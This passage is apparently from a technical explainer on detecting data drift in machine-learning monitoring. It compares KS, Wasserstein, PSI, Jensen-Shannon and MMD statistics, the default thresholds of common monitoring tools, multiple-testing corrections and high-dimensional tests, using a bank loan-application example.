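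In two NannyML simulations, the Jensen-Shannon distance changed with sample size only when the samples were drawn at random. The first simulation fixed the shares of two categories at 50/50 in the reference sample and 80/20 in the current one. This removed the sampling noise, so the distance stayed the same as the current sample grew from 100 to 1,000 observations. The second drew both samples at random from the same binomial distribution, with 5,000 observations in the reference sample and 100 to 3,000 in the current one. The distance fell as the current sample grew, from roughly 0.1 to 0.03 according to the formula, so the smallest of these unshifted samples would be close to triggering an alarm under the usual default.

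### Statistical and practical significance

In very large samples, a difference can easily be statistically significant without being practically significant, meaning large enough to act on.

du Pisanie and colleagues illustrate this with gender. Half of a bank's 100,000 customers were men when it built its model, and 50.5% of another 100,000 are men now. Their simulated KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it rejects stability "at all reasonable nominal significance levels", though they expect most practitioners to shrug at such a change. The p-value is too low, because the simulation treats the original 50% as exact even though it also comes from a sample. Allowing for chance in both samples raises it to about 2.5%, which is still significant at the usual 5% level but not at 1%. Their point holds all the same, since with a million customers in each sample the p-value would be about one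 in a trillion.

The same thing happened in the US cancer registry data, where Lu and colleagues found small but significant differences between most pairs of years. Between 2015 and 2016, for instance, the share of men among new patients rose from 47.3% to 47.7%. A chi-square test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.0002, below the study's corrected threshold of 0.0023. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001.

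Lu and colleagues attribute the significant results to a likely "type-I error caused by our large sample". A type I error is a false alarm, and a large sample doesn't make false alarms more common in a valid test. The share of men very probably did change, as the test indicated, but a hospital can't tell from that result whether its model still suits its patients.

A monitoring team can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter significance level. If an alarm is correct but the shift is trivial, a stricter level only postpones the alarm until the samples grow. Tightening the level from 5% to 0.1% raises the threshold for D by a factor of only 1.4, and doubling both samples cancels that increase.

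### What monitoring tools do by default

When the reference sample has more than 1,000 observations, Evidently AI's library applies its cut-off of 0.1 to the normalised W1 for numerical columns and to the Jensen-Shannon distance for categorical ones. The size of the current sample does not affect which metric the library uses.

The default works for the bank's weekly check. With 20,000 reference applications and 800 current ones, the normalised W1 averages 0.046 when nothing has changed. But if a small branch compared its own 100 weekly applications with the same reference sample, W1 would average 0.13 even without a shift, and the default would raise an alarm in most weeks. A KS test would have kept the false positive rate near 5%, but the library has switched away from it because the reference sample is large.

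For text, the same library does calibrate its check when the reference sample is small. It trains a classifier to tell reference texts from current ones and raises an alarm only if the classifier's score is above the 95th percentile of scores from 1,000 random classifiers. For larger reference samples, it uses a fixed cut-off.

NannyML sets its thresholds by dividing the reference data into chunks, such as weeks, and computing the statistic for each one. According to NannyML's *Thresholds*, the default alarm level is the mean of these values plus three standard deviations. Nuyttens's *Source code for nannyml.drift.univariate.calculator* applies this rule to the KS statistic, the Wasserstein distance and the Jensen-Shannon distance. Another version of the code used a fixed cut-off of 0.1 for the Jensen-Shannon distance.

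Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor compares D itself, rather than its p-value, with a threshold. In AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)*, that threshold is 0.1, and a column violates it when D is larger. In large samples, a D of 0.1 corresponds to a rise of 2.5 years in average age, so the smaller shift in the running example would pass. In small samples, chance alone can bring D to 0.1, as it would in about 27% of unshifted weeks at the branch with 100 applications a week. For cases with too few observations, the schema also offers a "robust" version of the comparison, based on the two-sample KS test. AWS keeps the service running for existing customers but plans no new features.

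Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists PSI, the Jensen-Shannon distance, the normalised Wasserstein distance and the KS test, and leaves the thresholds to the user. Its default for the current sample is all the data since the previous scheduled check, so changing the schedule also changes the sample size. If the bank moved from weekly to daily checks, each batch would shrink from 800 applications to about 114. The average PSI without a shift would rise from 0.012 to 0.08, and a cut-off that had worked for months would start to raise false alarms. (How to repeat a daily test without accumulating false alarms is a separate problem.)

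### Subsampling

Evidently AI suggests sampling from a large data set before running the KS test, and using a power analysis to choose the sample size. The power analysis gives the number of observations the test needs to reliably detect the smallest shift that matters. At that sample size, the test detects larger shifts more easily and usually misses much smaller ones.

Subsampling makes the verdict depend partly on which observations the software happens to draw. Two analysts who each take 1,000 applications from the same large batch may reach opposite conclusions about a moderate shift. The bank can avoid this and get a similar tolerance by computing D from all the data and comparing it with 0.061, the 5% threshold for two samples of 1,000. This is no longer a significance test at the 5% level, but in a large batch the verdict hardly varies.

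Subsampling has a better justification when computing time is the constraint, as with MMD's pairwise comparisons.

### Effect-size cut-offs

A cut-off on the size of the change avoids flagging trivial differences in large samples. W1 is convenient for this because a bank can decide that a shift of less than two years in applicants' ages doesn't matter and set the cut-off at two years. To use PSI, the bank would first have to convert those two years into a PSI value, which depends on the shape of the change.

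du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size for binned data. For each category, they divide the change in its share by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share in the reference sample. They then average the results, weighting each category by q. In the gender example, the answer is 0.01, far below their proposed cut-off of 0.1. For the running example with ten equal bins it is about 0.05, which would also pass.

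They describe the measure as immune to the problem of large samples, which is true because the sample size doesn't appear in the formula. Small samples still affect it. With a fixed reference distribution and m current observations, the average absolute change due to chance in a category's share q is about 0.8·√(q(1 − q)/m). Dividing by √(q(1 − q)) leaves 0.8/√m for every category, so the weighted average is also 0.8/√m, however many categories there are. This is 0.1 at 64 observations. Their simulations used 10,000 customers, where chance contributes less than 0.01.

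### Calibrating at the actual batch size

Null calibration removes the small-sample problem if the unshifted batches are the same size as the ones the monitor will really check. For a binned variable, du Pisanie and colleagues give a simple algorithm:

1. Draw m simulated customers at random from the reference shares, where m is the size of the current batch.
2. Compute the statistic between the simulated shares and the reference shares.
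3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

The algorithm needs no current data, so the bank can prepare a threshold for each batch size in advance. It treats the reference shares as exact, which is a fair approximation with 20,000 reference applications and 800 current ones because the reference sample contributes only about 4% of the noise. If the two samples were the same size, the algorithm would ignore half the noise and set the thresholds much too low. For PSI and JSD, the chi-square formula gives the same kind of threshold without simulation, but Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend using it only when the smaller sample has at least 400 observations.

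The simulation treats customers as independent of one another, which may not be true of real customers. NannyML's method uses real chunks, so its thresholds also reflect ordinary variation from week to week, such as a burst of applications after payday. But the bank's 20,000 reference applications make only 25 chunks of 800, so the method's estimates of the mean and standard deviation are uncertain.

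Each of those chunks is also part of the reference sample it is compared with, so it looks more like the reference than a new batch would. In large-sample theory, this overlap lowers a typical Jensen-Shannon distance by about 4% with 25 chunks and by 18% with five. A longer history helps with both problems, provided that nothing shifted during it.

The false positive rate of a three-standard-deviation threshold depends on the statistic. It would be 0.13% for a normal variable, but these statistics have null distributions with long right tails. With large, independent samples, the rate is about 0.3% for a ten-bin Jensen-Shannon distance and 0.9% for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the reference values would give the intended rate directly, but estimating the top 1% takes hundreds of chunks.

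Calibration doesn't solve the large-sample problem, because the calibrated threshold shrinks as the batches grow. A bank that wants protection from both problems can also set an effect-size cut-off, and raise an alarm only when the statistic exceeds both the threshold and the cut-off.

Suppose it chooses a PSI of 0.04, about the value for a two-year rise in average age, as the smallest change worth investigating. The calibrated threshold is 0.022 for its weekly batches of 800 and would be 0.001 for a batch of 100,000. Both are below 0.04, so the 0.04 cut-off applies in either case. At the branch with 100 applications a week, however, the calibrated threshold is 0.17, so a two-year rise will usually go unnoticed. To lower that threshold to 0.04, the branch would have to pool about 430 applications, which means waiting more than four weeks for each check.

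## Which changes in a single variable does each statistic catch or miss?

The running example changes only the mean. A variable can also spread out, develop heavier tails, shift in only one subgroup or gain a few extreme values, and the five statistics respond very differently to these changes. Simulations by NannyML show many of these differences, but they are demonstrations by a tool maker, and some of the shifts are far larger than a bank would ever see.

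### A moved mean

NannyML moved the mean of a normal variable by up to seven standard deviations, with 1,000 observations per sample and 500 trials at each step. The Jensen-Shannon distance, D and W1 all rose roughly linearly up to a shift of one standard deviation. At larger shifts, the first two levelled off near their maximum of 1, while W1 kept growing. The levelling off therefore rarely matters for detection, but it does matter for judging how bad a large shift is. Once two distributions no longer overlap, doubling the distance between them doubles W1 and leaves the other two at 1.

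The amount of data a test needs to detect a small shift depends on the shape of the variable's distribution. In *The AUGUST Two-Sample Test* (2021), a Wasserstein test beat the KS test when a normal variable shifted, but the KS test did better for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. This is partly because a small shift opens the widest gap between the CDFs where the density is highest. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, W1 is the same for both variables, but D is 0.080 for the normal variable and 0.132 for the Laplace variable. The KS threshold falls to 0.080 at about 580 observations per sample, and to 0.132 at about 210.

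### A wider spread

Suppose the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2. The two CDFs cross in the middle, with a modest gap on each side, so D is only 0.044. The KS threshold falls to that value only when each sample has about 1,900 observations. PSI with ten bins is 0.043, slightly more than the running example's 0.038. About 70% of it comes from the two outermost bins, whose shares each grow from 10% to 14.3%. W1 is 0.16, and MMD² is 0.0067, slightly below the running example's 0.0077.

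NannyML describes D as highly sensitive to small increases in spread. D does rise quickly compared with its own maximum, but a test has to distinguish that rise from chance, and there the KS test does poorly. Rolke (2024), in *Power Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data*, compared tests on pairs of distributions that agree in three of four properties (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis) and differ in the fourth. There were 20 pairs for each property and 500 observations per sample. Rolke tuned the size of most differences so that the best test would detect them about 80% of the time. The average power was:

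| What differs | KS | W1 | Chi-square, ten bins | Anderson-Darling | Zhang's ZC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52% | 53% | 51% | 68% | 78% |
| Variance | 17% | 24% | 36% | 34% | 80% |
| Skewness | 28% | about 20% | 61% | 36% | 69% |
| Kurtosis | 19% | 15% | 41% | 24% | 72% |

The chi-square column is a good guide to PSI and JSD with calibrated thresholds, since all three are nearly the same test in large samples. These binned tests detect a change in the mean about as often as KS and W1 do, and they detect the other changes more often. Rolke didn't include MMD but did include a related test, Epps-Singleton, which compares the samples' average sine and cosine waves at two frequencies. Its power was between 62% and 75% in all four rows. This suggests that MMD may also do well on these changes, although the two tests weight the frequencies differently.

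DataEval's *Distribution Shift* recommends the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the CDFs, for detecting subtle changes in variance. But in Rolke's study, its power against such changes was 18%, practically the same as the KS test's.

### Heavier tails

A change that only rearranges values within the lowest 5% of a distribution moves the CDFs apart by at most 0.05, so the KS test easily misses it. The Anderson-Darling test, a common remedy, divides each squared gap by F(1 − F), where F is the pooled CDF, because gaps in the tails vary less by chance. A gap of 0.01 at the 1st percentile then counts about as much as a gap of 0.05 at the median.

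Linden (2026), in *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests*, compared the KS and Anderson-Darling tests in simulations. When values near the 5th and 95th percentiles moved outwards, the Anderson-Darling test detected the change in 91% of simulations with 4,000 observations in total, compared with 14% for the KS test. When the change was near the quartiles, the KS test detected it in 45% of simulations with 1,000 observations, compared with 19% for the Anderson-Darling test. The Anderson-Darling test did modestly better when the whole distribution shifted. Engmann and Cousineau, in *Comparing distributions*, also found it more powerful than the KS test when only location or scale changed.

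Zhang's ZC, which builds on likelihood ratios, puts even more weight on the tails and did best overall in Rolke's study. But when Rolke tested single samples against a uniform distribution, ZC had only 18% power to detect a narrow bump in the middle, compared with 44% for the KS test. According to DataEval, the Anderson-Darling test, which also gives the tails extra weight, may react to noise there that doesn't affect the model.

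W1, by contrast, can be too sensitive to heavy tails. NannyML compared a normal reference sample with samples from the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. W1 varied widely from sample to sample, while D and the Jensen-Shannon distance stayed stable. The true W1 between these two distributions is infinite, so the value computed from any sample depends mostly on the few most extreme draws. *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (2020) proposes a statistic that combines W1's use of distance with the Anderson-Darling weighting.

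### One of two modes moves

Many variables have two peaks, or modes, because they mix two groups. Suppose half the bank's reference applicants are aged 25 and the other half 55. The table shows four possible changes. The Jensen-Shannon distance uses base-2 logarithms, and MMD uses a bandwidth of 10 years.

| Current ages | D | W1 | JS distance | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 65 | 0.5 | 5 years | 0.71 | 0.20 |
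| 35 and 65 | 0.5 | 10 years | 1 | 0.34 |
| 55 and 65 | 0.5 | 20 years | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 30 and 60 | 0.5 | 5 years | 1 | 0.11 |

NannyML found the same patterns with pairs of normal curves. If the younger group ages by ten years after the older group has done so, D doesn't change, because the second gap is no larger than the first. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the same in the first and third rows, since half of the current applicants in both still have an age found in the reference sample. W1 is the same in the first and last rows, although one group kept its age in the first and neither did in the last. For a model that learned only from 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds, the change in the last row could be more serious than the one in the first. Without a fix for empty bins, PSI is infinite in all four rows.

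### A few extreme values

Suppose the reference distribution is N(0,1), and a fault raises 1% of the current values by 100 standard deviations. In the bank's data, this could happen if some incomes were recorded in cents instead of dollars. If incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, an applicant who earns $30,000 would appear to earn $3 million, which is 99 standard deviations too high.

- W1: 1% of the probability moves 100 standard deviations, so W1 = 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. That is ten times Evidently AI's default cut-off.
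- D: between the ordinary values and the faulty ones, the reference CDF is 1 and the current CDF is 0.99, so D = 0.01. The KS threshold falls to that level at about 37,000 observations per sample.
- PSI: with ten equal bins and open outer edges, every bin loses 1% of its members and the top bin receives them all. Nine bins now hold 9.9% and the top one holds 10.9%, so PSI = 9 × 0.001 × ln(0.1/0.099) + 0.009 × ln(0.109/0.1) ≈ 0.0009.

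The Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.01 and MMD² about 0.0001, so these two would also miss the fault in samples of ordinary size.

*Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting anomalies in shipping data, uses this kind of PSI check, with up to ten bins, open-ended outer bins and a floor of 0.000001 for empty shares. It flags a feature as drifted if its PSI reaches 0.25, or if its PSI reaches 0.1 and a KS test is significant. The check would miss the faulty incomes, whose PSI is far below both thresholds. Adding an eleventh bin for values above the reference maximum would raise their PSI about a hundredfold, to about 0.09, but nearly all of that value depends on the choice of floor.

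W1's strong reaction to extreme values is useful when the values come from a fault. *Deequ* points out that machine-learning pipelines make implicit assumptions about the scales of variables, and that violating them can cause crashes or wrong predictions. The reaction is a nuisance when the values are genuine. Among 800 weekly applicants, one person with an income 80 standard deviations above the mean adds about 0.1 to W1, which is enough to trigger an alarm at the default threshold. NannyML got the same result by moving a single data point further and further out, and advises against W1 for data that can contain extreme outliers.

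Faulty values in the reference sample make the normalised W1 too small. If 1% of the reference values were 100 standard deviations too high, the sample's standard deviation, which divides W1, would be about ten times too large, and the normalised W1 of a later shift would be about ten times too small. A limit on plausible incomes would catch the fault in either sample, so the bank wouldn't need to choose its shift statistic for how it handles faulty values.

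### New, vanishing and crowded categories

For unordered categories, the choice is mainly between PSI and JSD. NannyML found the Jensen-Shannon distance more sensitive to a category that appears than to one that disappears. The difference comes from the category's starting share. JSD is symmetric, so a fall from 5% to zero counts exactly as much as a rise from zero to 5%. But when a large category starts to shrink, its first few percentage points of loss add little to JSD. A fall from 30% to 25% contributes only 0.001, compared with 0.017 for a rise from zero to 5%.

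Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends JSD when some categories are rare enough to have no observations in a sample. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that JSD's upper limit makes it less sensitive. This may be a disadvantage in monitoring, but with calibrated thresholds it matters only when some categories are nearly empty.

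The Jensen-Shannon distance can miss a change in one category when a variable has many categories. NannyML drew 7,000 observations per sample from 200 equally common categories, then added many extra observations to one of them. The Jensen-Shannon distance barely changed because it adds up contributions from every category, and chance differences in the other 199 obscured the real one. The L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference in any single category's share, showed the change clearly.

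Suppose one category's share doubles from 0.5% to 1%. In samples of this size, PSI averages 0.057 by chance alone and typically varies by 0.006. The doubling adds only 0.0035, so a calibrated test on PSI would detect it in about 15% of checks. L-infinity, the largest difference in any single category's share, exceeds 0.44 percentage points by chance in only 5% of checks. The doubling changes the share by 0.5 points, so a test on L-infinity would detect it about two-thirds of the time.

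L-infinity is worse at detecting the loss of a rare category. If 1% of the bank's applicants used to live in employer housing and none do now, that share has changed by one percentage point, but with 800 applicants, chance alone typically moves the share of renters by almost two. JSD would detect this loss. The threshold for L-infinity also has to suit the number of categories. Google Cloud's `ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW` function uses L-infinity by default for categorical features, with a threshold of 0.3. With 200 equally common categories, one would have to grow from 0.5% to over 30% of the data to exceed that threshold.

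Ba breaks the test statistic down by category and lists the categories that contribute more than twice the average. This helps an analyst find the source of an alarm, but with 200 categories, chance alone would put about 30 on the list. Ba also uses the sign of a contribution to show whether the category has grown or shrunk, but contributions in the two-sample formula are never negative, so the analyst has to compare the category's shares in the two samples.

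### The changes side by side

The table gives each statistic's true value for a normal reference distribution. The Jensen-Shannon distance uses natural logarithms, and MMD uses a bandwidth of one standard deviation. In the third row, the variable changes from normal to Laplace but keeps its mean and standard deviation. The alarm levels in the last row are 5% thresholds for 1,000 observations per sample, except the one for W1, which is Evidently AI's default cut-off of 0.1. These alarm levels don't apply to the row on categories.

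| Change | D | Normalised W1 | PSI, ten bins | JS distance, ten bins | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.2 standard deviations | 0.080 | 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.069 | 0.0077 |
| Standard deviation rises by 20% | 0.044 | 0.16 | 0.043 | 0.073 | 0.0067 |
| Sharper peak and heavier tails | 0.062 | 0.15 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.0066 |
| 1% of values jump by 100 standard deviations | 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
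| New category takes 1% | unsuitable | unsuitable | infinite | 0.059 | depends on kernel |
| Alarm level | 0.061 | 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.0015 |

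## What happens when there are many features?

If the bank's data has 100 columns instead of one, the bank can test each column separately or compare whole applications at once. Both get harder as the number of columns grows.

### One test per feature

If the bank runs a KS test at the 5% level on each of d independent columns and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵈ, which is 40% for 10 columns and 99.4% for 100. With the Bonferroni correction, the bank tests each column at a level of 5%/d. The chance of any false alarm is never more than the sum of the columns' separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% whether or not the columns are independent.

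The correction raises each feature's threshold. The table gives the threshold for the bank's 20,000 reference and 800 current applications. Its last column shows how large two equal samples must each be for the threshold to fall to 0.080, the D in the running example.

| Columns | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Corrected level per column | Bank's threshold for D | Observations per sample |
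|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.049 | 580 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.062 | 940 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.05% | 0.073 | 1,310 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.005% | 0.083 | 1,670 |

Going from one column to 100 more than doubles the data needed, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 28%.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when columns carry the same information. If all 100 columns were copies of one another, the false alarm rate would be 0.05% instead of 5%. A permutation test avoids this by shuffling whole applications and using the largest D in any column as its statistic. The shuffled data keep the correlations between columns, so the threshold reflects them.

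A bank that wants to know which columns have changed can control the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged columns that have not changed. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the d p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 5%/d, and flags the first k columns. Suppose the five smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0013, 0.0019 and 0.0024, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags only the first, because its limit is 0.0005. Benjamini-Hochberg flags all five, because the fifth p-value is below 5 × 0.0005 = 0.0025.

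In return, up to one in 20 flagged columns will on average be a false alarm. The procedure helps less with noticing that anything has changed at all. When nothing has changed, every flagged column is false, so a 5% false discovery rate also limits the chance of flagging any column to 5%. (The guarantee holds for independent columns and for some kinds of positive dependence.)

### Changes that no single column shows

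Suppose the bank scales age and income so that each is N(0,1). Their correlation was 0.6 in the reference period and is −0.6 now, so older applicants used to earn more than younger ones and now earn less. Each column by itself is still N(0,1), so the true values of D, W1, PSI and JSD are zero for both columns, and more data will not help them detect the change. Yet the share of applicants who are above average in both age and income has fallen from 35% to 15%.

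A joint test such as MMD can detect this. With a bandwidth of one standard deviation, the MMD² between the two sets of age-income pairs is 0.061, far above the bank's 5% threshold of about 0.001.

Hinder and colleagues simulated changes in the relationship between two variables, using streams of 750 observations. In one set-up, the correlation between two normal variables changed sign. In another, a pattern of two overlapping squares rotated by 90 degrees. By default, they added three columns of pure noise to each pair. Column-by-column KS tests did about as well as random guessing at telling windows with a shift from windows without one. A random forest trained to separate old from new data also struggled, because each of its splits uses a single column, but the kernel methods did not have this trouble.

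Adding noise columns made every method, including MMD, worse at detecting shift. Hinder and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked shifted windows above unshifted ones. This score doesn't depend on a threshold, so a Bonferroni correction would not have improved the KS test's score. With more unshifted columns, the smallest p-value among them shrinks by chance and is harder to distinguish from the result of a real shift. Hinder and colleagues advise against column-by-column tests for high-dimensional data, especially where false alarms have serious consequences.

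### Does MMD escape the problem?

The error in estimating MMD² shrinks as 1/√n, and the bound that Gretton and colleagues proved for it doesn't contain the number of columns. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* argues that such results led people to believe, wrongly, that MMD tests work well in high dimensions. A test has to distinguish MMD² from zero, which is hard when MMD² is smaller than the estimation error, even if that error is small.

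For normal data with independent columns of standard deviation 1, and a bandwidth set by the median heuristic,

MMD² ≈ 0.3·‖δ‖²/d,

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared shifts in the columns' means. If only age moves, by the running example's 0.2 standard deviations, MMD² is 0.0011 with 10 columns and 0.00012 with 100. The bank's threshold falls too, but only from about 0.0003 to 0.0001.

A narrower bandwidth makes the problem worse. With 100 columns and a bandwidth of one standard deviation, two typical applicants have a similarity of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

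Earlier simulations had given conflicting results on whether dimension matters, which the paper attributes to the shifts they used. In both cases below, the reference distribution is normal with mean zero in every column. Gretton and colleagues changed the mean to (1,1,…,1), shifting every column, and found that power fell only slightly as they added columns. Another paper changed it to (1,0,…,0), shifting only one column, and found that power fell fast.

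The paper proposes comparing a test's power across dimensions only under "fair alternatives", which keep the KL divergence between the two distributions constant as the dimension grows. KL divergence limits how well any test can tell two distributions apart. For these normal distributions it is ½‖δ‖², which is ½ in any dimension for a shift of (1,0,…,0) but d/2 for a shift of (1,1,…,1). The second shift therefore gets easier to detect with every column added, which hides the power the test loses in higher dimensions.

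Under fair alternatives, MMD's power fell as the dimension grew for every bandwidth tried. This happened when one column's mean shifted, in both normal and Laplace data, and when one normal column's variance rose from 1 to 4. The median heuristic gave the highest power for the mean-shifted normal data, but larger bandwidths did better for the Laplace data.

A year later, several of the same researchers qualified the result. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* considers distributions that differ only in their means. For n observations per sample and a weak shift, the power of a 5% test is about

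Φ(n‖δ‖²/√(8d) − 1.64).

The bank therefore needs 10 times as much data to keep the same power with 100 times as many columns. It would need 100 times as much with the faster estimator, which uses each observation only once. The formula holds for any bandwidth well above the median heuristic's, and in the simulations the heuristic's bandwidth did equally well.

MMD has the same power here as tests designed only to compare means, even though it can also detect other changes. When the columns are uncorrelated and have equal variances, no test can do better against the least favourable shift of a given size. Switching to another general-purpose test would therefore not remove the loss of power.

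A test can still do better against particular shifts. The next table applies the same large-sample theory to the bank's weekly check, assuming independent columns and a total shift ‖δ‖ of 0.2. The column-by-column tests compare means and use the Bonferroni correction.

| Columns | MMD | Column by column, one column moves by 0.2 | Column by column, all move by 0.2/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | almost 100% | 79% |
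| 100 | 63% | 98% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 93% | 6% |

MMD's power depends only on ‖δ‖, so it is the same whether a shift of that size is in one column or spread across all of them. MMD is better suited to detecting slight changes across all columns, but column-by-column tests are better suited to detecting a fault in one field, even with 1,000 columns, so the advice from Hinder and colleagues is too broad.

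### What MMD can still detect in high dimensions

MMD can detect changes in correlation that column-by-column tests miss, but it loses much of this advantage when there are many columns and little data.

This happens because distances between observations become nearly equal. For independent standard normal columns, the squared distance between two applicants averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). With two columns, both are 4. With 1,000 columns, the average is 2,000 and the standard deviation only 89. The Gaussian kernel is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so MMD compares little more than average squared distances. These depend on the columns' means and total variance, but not on their correlations.

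If age and income are two of 100 otherwise independent columns and their correlation flips from 0.6 to −0.6, MMD² with the median heuristic is only 0.00002, a fifth of the bank's threshold.

Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, prove that if only the dependence between columns changes and every column keeps its marginal distribution, the power of permutation tests based on MMD or the closely related energy distance doesn't approach 100% as the dimension grows. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, find the same limits for the energy distance. They propose measuring the distance between two observations as the square root of the sum of the absolute differences in all columns. Tests using this distance can detect a change in any column's distribution. To detect changes in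 dependence, the user has to group related columns, using subject knowledge to choose the groups.

These results assume far more columns than observations, whereas the bank has 800 new applications and 100 columns. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, work out what MMD can detect as the number of observations grows relative to the number of columns, d. If the total number of observations grows more slowly than √d, MMD detects only changes in means and total variance. If it grows faster than √d but more slowly than d^1.5, MMD also detects changes in covariances, and with still more data it detects changes in higher moments. These are rates of growth, so the bank can't use them to calculate how many applications it needs.

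*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) reaches a similarly positive conclusion for moderately high dimensions. It also shows that MMD, divided by an estimate of its standard deviation, is approximately normal when both the samples and the dimension are large. The bank could then read the p-value from a normal table instead of shuffling.

Some changes still go undetected. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) compares two distributions that have the same mean and occupy alternate corners of a cube, in a checkerboard pattern. With 100 points per sample, none of the distance-based kernels detected the difference by dimension 16. Each distribution then occupies 32,768 corners, so a sample includes almost none of them.

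Real data are often simpler than their number of columns suggests. A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but neighbouring pixels are similar and most combinations never occur. Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that if the data lie on or near a smooth surface of low dimension, the power of a kernel test depends on the dimension of that surface rather than the number of columns. In their experiments, the tests kept their power as image resolution increased. For handwritten digits, the tests worked better with bandwidths much smaller than the median heuristic gives. The noise columns in the fair-alternative simulations are therefore close to a worst case.

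Another approach is to keep only the leading components of MMD, the few directions that account for most of the variation in the kernel's features. According to *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025), this increases power if the shift is concentrated in those components. If the shift lies in the discarded components, the shortened test has no useful power, though the full MMD also does poorly.

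### Wasserstein distances and bins

In one dimension, W1 pairs up sorted values. Whole applications have no such order, so software has to search for the matching with the smallest total distance, and the matched applications get farther apart as columns are added. Suppose the bank has ten independent columns, each uniform between 0 and 1. Even if nothing has changed, a current applicant's nearest neighbour among the 20,000 reference applicants is on average more than 1.1 standard deviations away. W1 cannot be smaller than this average, which is more than five times a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in one column.

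Adding data reduces the distance very slowly. Halving the spacing between points in ten dimensions takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many points, so the bank would need about 20 million reference applications to halve the distance. In d dimensions the factor is 2ᵈ, so the amount of data W1 needs grows exponentially with the number of columns. A permutation test accounts for the inflated baseline, but a small shift barely changes W1 when most of its value comes from gaps between the samples.

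The sliced Wasserstein distance reduces the problem to one dimension. It projects every application onto a random direction, computes the ordinary W1 between the two sets of projected values, and averages the results over many directions. Computing each W1 requires only sorting the projected values. With infinitely many directions, the average is zero only if the two distributions are identical. When age and income are the only columns and their correlation flips, the distance is about 0.32, because the spread along the diagonals changes even though the spread along the axes doesn't.

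Averaging over random directions dilutes shifts that affect few columns. If one of 100 columns moves by 0.2 standard deviations, a random direction picks up only about 8% of the movement, or 0.016, which is less than the 0.046 that the bank's W1 in a single column averages by chance alone. Using the direction that shows the shift most clearly avoids this, but the test must then account for having searched for it. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) uses this approach and learns the projection from the data.

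PSI and JSD have too little data with even fewer features. Ten bins per column make 1,000 cells for three columns and 100,000 for five. If the 100,000 cells are equally likely and the distribution hasn't changed, about 82% of the current applicants fall in cells that contain no reference applicant. PSI is then infinite and JSD is close to its maximum. Using a decision tree to choose the bins can keep the number of cells manageable, but PSI and JSD still can't detect changes within a cell.

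### Reducing the dimension first

The bank can instead compress each application into a few numbers and test those. Compression may hide a shift but cannot create one, as long as the bank doesn't fit the compression to the data it then tests.

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the reference data vary most, but later data may shift in other directions. For the correlated ages and incomes, the first component is proportional to their sum. Its variance falls from 1.6 to 0.4 when the correlation flips, so a KS test on it gives a D of 0.16. But if applicants' ages rise by 0.2 standard deviations and their incomes fall by the same amount, the sum doesn't change and the test misses the shift.

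Random projections don't favour directions with high variance, but they dilute a shift in one column, as the sliced Wasserstein distance does. Hinder and colleagues note that researchers have suggested using them to detect changes in correlation, but warn that they may not work well in practice.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. The bank can run a two-sample test on the codes, which can capture curved patterns that PCA misses. Monitoring the reconstruction error is a common shortcut, but it detects only changes that make applications harder or easier to reconstruct. If the most typical applicants are replaced by others who are equally easy to reconstruct, the error stays the same.

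Hinder and colleagues advise against monitoring any such model loss. They tested five related methods, including isolation forests and density estimates, and made the shifts four times as strong because the methods did poorly at the original strength.

### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

The bank can train a classifier on half of the data to predict which period each record came from. It raises an alarm if the classifier's accuracy on the other half, with equal numbers of records from each period, is significantly above 50%.

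For N(0,1) against N(0.2,1), the best rule classifies every value above 0.1 as "current" and is right 54% of the time. With 400 held-out applications from each period, the alarm threshold is 52.9%, so the bank would detect the shift in about 73% of weeks. With many columns, the classifier needs more training data to learn the rule.

The type of classifier determines which shifts the test can find. When the correlation between age and income flips, logistic regression on the two columns finds nothing, because both groups have the same means. A rule that checks whether age and income are on the same side of their averages identifies the group correctly 70% of the time. In simulations by Hinder and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour classifier was the best of four types at detecting changes in correlation and the worst at detecting a simple move of the whole distribution.

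### When is it sound to test the model's outputs?

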